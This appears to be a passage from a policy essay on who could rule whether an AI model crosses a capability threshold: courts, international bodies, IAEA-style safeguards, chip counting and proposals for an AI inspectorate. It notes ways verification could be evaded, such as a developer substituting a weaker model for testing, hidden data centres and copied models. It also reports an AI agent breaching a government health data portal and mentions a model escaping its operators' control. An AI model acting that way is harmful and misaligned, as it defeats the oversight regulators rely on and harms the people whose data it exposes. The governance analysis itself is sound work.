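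For AI models, a court's interim decision may in practice be final. If a restriction stays in place, the model could be obsolete by the time the developer wins. If a judge lifts the restriction and the developer lets people download the model, no later ruling can recall the copies. Interim orders therefore remove most of the delay, but the judge must decide on whatever evidence is ready in the first few weeks.

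### Who would sue over a miss?

Federal judges keep their jobs for life, don't sell AI models and don't need a developer's goodwill to get their next case. They usually have to explain their decisions in public. Lin's 59-page order gave outsiders a detailed account, which the government had not volunteered, of how the government had reached its decision. Courts are more independent than any of the adjudicators considered so far and better at giving public reasons, but they can act only when somebody sues.

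If an agency wrongly restricts a model, the developer has an obvious injury and plenty of money for lawyers. But if the agency wrongly rules that a model hasn't reached the level, the people at risk often don't know it, and those who do may be unable to sue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In 2024 it unanimously held that doctors couldn't challenge looser FDA rules on an abortion pill, because the rules hadn't injured them. The EU's courts also limit challenges by outsiders, who usually have to show that a decision affects them individually.

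This one-sidedness can influence an agency before anyone goes to court. Suppose the agency shares the public's losses of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, but expects a lawsuit that adds a loss of 1 whenever it rules "reached". By the earlier formula, its cut-off rises from 1/10 to 2/10, so it would release some models that the public would want restrained. Congress could reduce the imbalance by requiring agencies to also publish reasons for "not reached" rulings and by letting groups such as hospitals or power companies challenge them. The Constitution would still require each group to show an injury of its own.

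## Could an international body decide, and what do nuclear safeguards show?

An American judge can't order a Chinese developer to withdraw a model, and no regulator can inspect a data centre in another country without that country's consent. But a model can do damage across borders. Australia's government said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. By late 2026 governments had four international arrangements for understanding what advanced AI can do, but none could rule on a particular model.

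### The bodies that exist

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) surveys research on what AI can do and how it might cause harm. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does similar work. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They analyse existing research and write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. Military AI is outside their remit. When a preliminary report came out in July 2026, UN News (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science can't guarantee that AI will not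 cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. His warning is about the state of the science and applies equally to every advanced model.

National AI institutes test models, and ten members have joined the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) coordinates. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member.

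The network has published three joint tests. In the pilot, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out their methods on Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download. NIST called the pilot a proof of concept. The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identify the models in that exercise's fraud and data-leak tests only by letters, and state that results and capabilities "are not the primary focus".

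*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent tests, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, and the United States didn't take part in the last one. The AI systems that marked the agents' behaviour were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An international ruling based on tests like these would depend heavily on one or two countries' institutes, and would be least reliable in the languages of the countries with the least control over the testing.

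The newest arrangement is between the United States and China. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist on China's technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The threshold would apply to incidents that had already happened, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital, and each government would presumably decide for itself whether an incident had met it.

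Before Trump and Xi met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim of the talks was to share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

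| Body | Job | Members | Access to models | Power to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Survey research | Over 100 independent experts, with advisers from 29 countries and three organisations | None of its own | None |
| UN scientific panel | Survey research for governments | 40 experts | None of its own | None |
| Network of institutes | Agree on how to test | Nine countries and the EU | Through its members | None |
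| US–China dialogue and channel | Exchange views, report incidents | Two governments | None announced | None |

### Surveying the evidence is a different job

By early December 2026, none of these bodies had publicly ruled on whether a named model had reached a capability level. Two of them exist to collect published research and judge how far it supports general conclusions, such as that AI systems are getting better at cyberattack. An adjudicator instead has to decide whether a specific version of a model has crossed a specific threshold, usually from evidence that hasn't been published yet. A yearly report would also come too late, since Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 5 after about two months.

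Synthesis uses public research and orders nobody to do anything, so governments that distrust each other can take part and developers have no reason to obstruct it. A body that issued rulings would lose this advantage. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because the office is a regulator. An international body that gained the power to rule might therefore get less access than the institutes have now, unless it also gained a legal right to it.

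The network could still make later rulings easier to compare. In 2026 it finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers scoring, the settings used to run a model, and how to draw out the model's full ability. METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol came from choices like these. But UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists other questions that members had left open, including how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model and how much to reveal about dangerous abilities.

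### How nuclear safeguards produce a ruling

People who want a stronger body usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is based in Vienna and checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts the agency's checks, known as safeguards. They work like this:

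1. The state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves each site.
2. IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with the site's records, count and weigh items, and send samples to laboratories. They leave seals and cameras behind, so that on the next visit they can tell whether anyone has moved anything.
3. The secretariat, which is the agency's professional staff, evaluates the evidence, and the Director General reports to the Board of Governors.
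4. The Board, on which 35 states sit, votes on whether the country has broken its agreement. A simple majority of those voting for or against is enough.
5. The Board reports a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or do nothing. Any of its five permanent members can veto action.

Technical staff produce the evidence, one group of governments rules on it, and another decides the consequence. A country has little chance to appeal. The standard agreement sends most disputes to arbitration, but not the Board's finding that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. The Board doesn't need proof that anything is missing, so it can act even when the evidence is inconclusive.

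### What 8 kg of plutonium does

Because nobody can inspect a government's intentions, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. It also sets a timeliness goal, which is how soon inspectors should be able to detect that such an amount is missing. The goal is shortest for material that a state could turn into weapon parts within days or weeks.

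| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Uranium-235 in fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium | 75 kg | 1 year |

Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of separated plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg. It should have 105 kg. If inspectors find only 97 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is one significant quantity.

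They don't have to open every container to notice. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. Anyone who wanted 8 kg would have to empty eight cans. To have a 90% chance of opening at least one empty can, inspectors need to check roughly:

200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)) ≈ 50 cans

Rival governments would probably never agree on whether a country wants a bomb. The main achievement of nuclear safeguards is to replace that political question with one that a technician can answer and governments can agree on, such as whether a can that should hold nuclear material is empty. The safeguards also set in advance how certain the technician must be.

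The 8 kg figure is partly a convention, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. Measurement can also be too imprecise to show that 8 kg is missing. A large plant may extract 8 tonnes of plutonium from spent fuel each year, and a 1% error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At such plants the agency has to rely on cameras, seals and frequent checks as well as the accounts.

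### Iraq's second set of buildings

Iraq accepted safeguards in the 1970s. Inspectors regularly visited its main declared nuclear site, Tuwaitha, and found the declared material where it should have been. During the 1980s Iraq built a large secret programme to enrich uranium, and did some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors didn't visit.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go wherever they wanted. On 28 June they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site near Falluja while Iraqi guards fired into the air. The Board found Iraq in breach 20 days later, on 18 July. It ruled quickly once it had evidence, but inspectors had missed the enrichment programme for most of a decade because their measurements, though correct, covered only what Iraq showed them.

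In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol to deal with this. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places that the state hasn't declared as holding nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces to look for microscopic traces of uranium. More than 140 countries now apply it, but it is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

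Iraq is also the best example of the agency getting a "not reached" ruling right. In March 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own search teams later confirmed he was right. An independent body can therefore rule correctly without changing what a powerful state does, if that state has already made up its mind.

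### Iran's two rulings

The Board has twice found Iran in breach, and both times the ruling came years after the evidence.

| | First finding | Second finding |
|---|---|---|
| Early evidence | August 2002: an exiled opposition group reveals a secret enrichment site at Natanz | February 2019: inspectors take samples at a warehouse in Turquzabad |
| Ruling | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| Time between | 37 months | 76 months |
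| Votes for | 22 | 19 |
| Votes against | 1 | 3 |
| Abstentions | 12 | 11 (two members did not vote) |

Most of the first delay was political. By November 2003 the Director General had reported that Iran had hidden its enrichment work for 18 years. The Board deplored this but didn't call it non-compliance, largely because Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and wanted to keep negotiating. It found Iran non-compliant only after Iran had restarted part of the programme in August 2005. Waiting may have been sensible, since it secured a pause, but the timing of the finding depended more on diplomacy than on when the facts became clear.

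In the second case, the samples contained traces of processed uranium that Iran never credibly explained. The Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 breached its safeguards agreement, and that the agency couldn't verify that Iran had kept all its nuclear material out of weapons. At about the same time, Director General Rafael Grossi said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Both statements can be true because the agreement requires Iran to account for its material, and it can fail to do that without building a weapon. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote. Iran accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack and suspended cooperation with it in early July, so inspectors ended up with less access than they had before the ruling.

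The voting rule mattered too. If a finding had needed two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, both would have failed.

In both cases the Board ruled on concealment, not on whether the material reached a significant quantity. Iran's failures included not declaring about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds that it imported in 1991, which is below the significant quantity of 10 tonnes for natural uranium. An AI agreement could likewise treat a hidden data centre as a breach, without anyone having to decide what the models inside it can do.

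### Counting chips

Computing hardware is the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, each chip is a physical object with a serial number, and training a frontier model takes large numbers of them. An agreement could set a "significant quantity" for chips, as nuclear safeguards do for nuclear material.

Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses it at 40% efficiency. To reach 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, in 90 days, a developer would need:

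10²⁵ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 3,200 chips

If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 4.5 megawatts, which would be easy to hide in an ordinary industrial area. A run 100 times larger would take 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal it. Inspectors could hope to find the largest training runs, but not every smaller one.

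The 3,200-chip figure also goes out of date, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 50 years as it is today. At the rate of improvement assumed in the earlier European example, the figure would have to fall to about 1,070 after a year and 360 after two. The agreement would need regular revision, and every revision would reopen the argument about whose data centres count.

A chip's purpose is harder to establish than plutonium's. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a large stock of it is suspicious in itself. The same chips can train a dangerous model, serve a harmless one to customers or forecast the weather. Inspectors can learn what a country could do by counting its chips, but they would need records from the machines to find out how the chips were used.

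### Where the comparison fails

Capability can't be weighed as nuclear material can. Even with a perfect count of chips, the adjudicator would still have to judge whether a model had reached a threshold such as Critical, and such thresholds are hard to apply because they require that judgement.

A model can also be copied. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium in a secret laboratory has to be missing from somewhere else. If someone copies a model, the original is still there, and the inspectors' count doesn't change. The copy might fill a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in about 13 minutes, while the IAEA's shortest timeliness goal for detecting diverted nuclear material is a month.

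Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle for AI testing than for nuclear inspections. An inspector can weigh plutonium without removing any or learning how to design a bomb, but an AI tester has to use the model, and a dishonest tester with enough access could steal it. Government testers would also want to keep their tasks secret, as with the classified American benchmark. One answer is to run agreed tests on the developer's computers and release only the result. That would protect the model, but both sides would have to trust the computers, and the developer could secretly substitute a weaker model.

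Perhaps the largest difference is that nuclear inspectors mostly check countries without the weapon, while AI inspectors would mostly have to check the two countries that lead. The United States and China hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to a UN panel finding reported in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). Both are also among the five states that the 1968 treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they volunteer.

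Arms treaties between the superpowers are a closer precedent for that. New START, between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year to check counts of missiles, bombers and warheads. It expired in February 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that there is little interest in new agreements of this kind, and that one on AI would be even harder to reach because cheating would be difficult to detect and neither side would want to disclose what it has.

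### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested in a blog post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. This authority would cover projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their release. The post did not explain who would sit on the authority or how it would reach a ruling.

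In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a less intrusive system in which an international organisation would certify countries, rather than models or companies, by checking whether each country's own regulator met an agreed standard. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and could stop selling chips to those countries. In civil aviation, an international body similarly audits how well national authorities supervise their airlines.

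Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a technical method that could establish how large a training run was and whether it followed agreed rules. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep enough records to prove how each snapshot was produced, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Authorities would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect enough unregistered ones to train in secret.

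Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published a much stricter draft treaty in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and the United States and China would lead enforcement.

| Proposal | What inspectors would check | Who would rule on a model's capability |
|---|---|---|
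| OpenAI's leaders | Systems above a threshold | The international authority |
| Trager and colleagues | National regulators | Each country's regulator |
| Shavit | Training runs and chips | Nobody; it verifies rules on training |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Chips and computing totals | Mostly nobody; size decides |

Only the plan from OpenAI's leaders clearly lets an international body decide whether a model has reached a capability level. The others replace that decision with something easier to verify, as the IAEA did, but these substitutes would lead to more errors. A limit on computing would misclassify some models, as the European presumption can, and certification would let a lenient regulator's mistakes affect everyone.

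### Sovereignty, speed and rivalry

The sovereignty objection is that no government would let foreigners decide whether its leading company may use its own model. The United States has been wary even of the UN panel, which has no powers. It asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel, according to New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts*. Having an international body certify national regulators would partly answer the objection, because each country would still make its own decisions.

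Countries without frontier developers, by contrast, might gain control from an international ruling, even if they were sometimes outvoted. RUSI points out that the Fable 5 case showed allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government wishes. Other governments also can't check the American threshold, because it is classified.

The Iranian cases best support the objection that an international body would be too slow. A body that took 37 months to decide would be ruling on a model several generations old. The Iraqi case suggests that inspectors and governors can act within weeks, but only when the evidence is striking and the accused has few allies. A different voting procedure could speed up decisions. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint of serious breach brought UN sanctions back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and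 any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

An AI body could copy the idea by letting its technical staff issue a provisional ruling that would stand unless a majority of governments overturned it within, say, two weeks. A friendly government could then no longer protect a developer by delaying the decision. But the staff's errors would matter more, and a wrongly restricted model would lose two weeks of its short commercial life.

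Rivalry between the United States and China is harder to design around. In November 2026, days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. Export controls also give China a reason to hide how many chips it has, particularly any it obtained in breach of the controls. An inspector would ask for that number first. The network of institutes would struggle to admit China while NIST describes the American member's work there as a way to "counter authoritarian influence".

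Supporters of an agreement reply that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1968 treaty during the Cold War, because both feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than they wanted to help their allies get them. The United States and China might both fear terrorists with AI-designed diseases, or a model that escapes its operators' control. This is a good argument for cooperating against third parties, but it does less to explain why either country would let the other examine its best model.

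War on the Rocks recommends judging the US–China talks as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the chance of a misunderstanding. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 was one such measure, and it led in 1987 to permanent centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks. In a comparable step for AI, each country could run the same tests on its own models and send the other the scores. Neither would have to hand over a model, but each would have to trust the other's scores.
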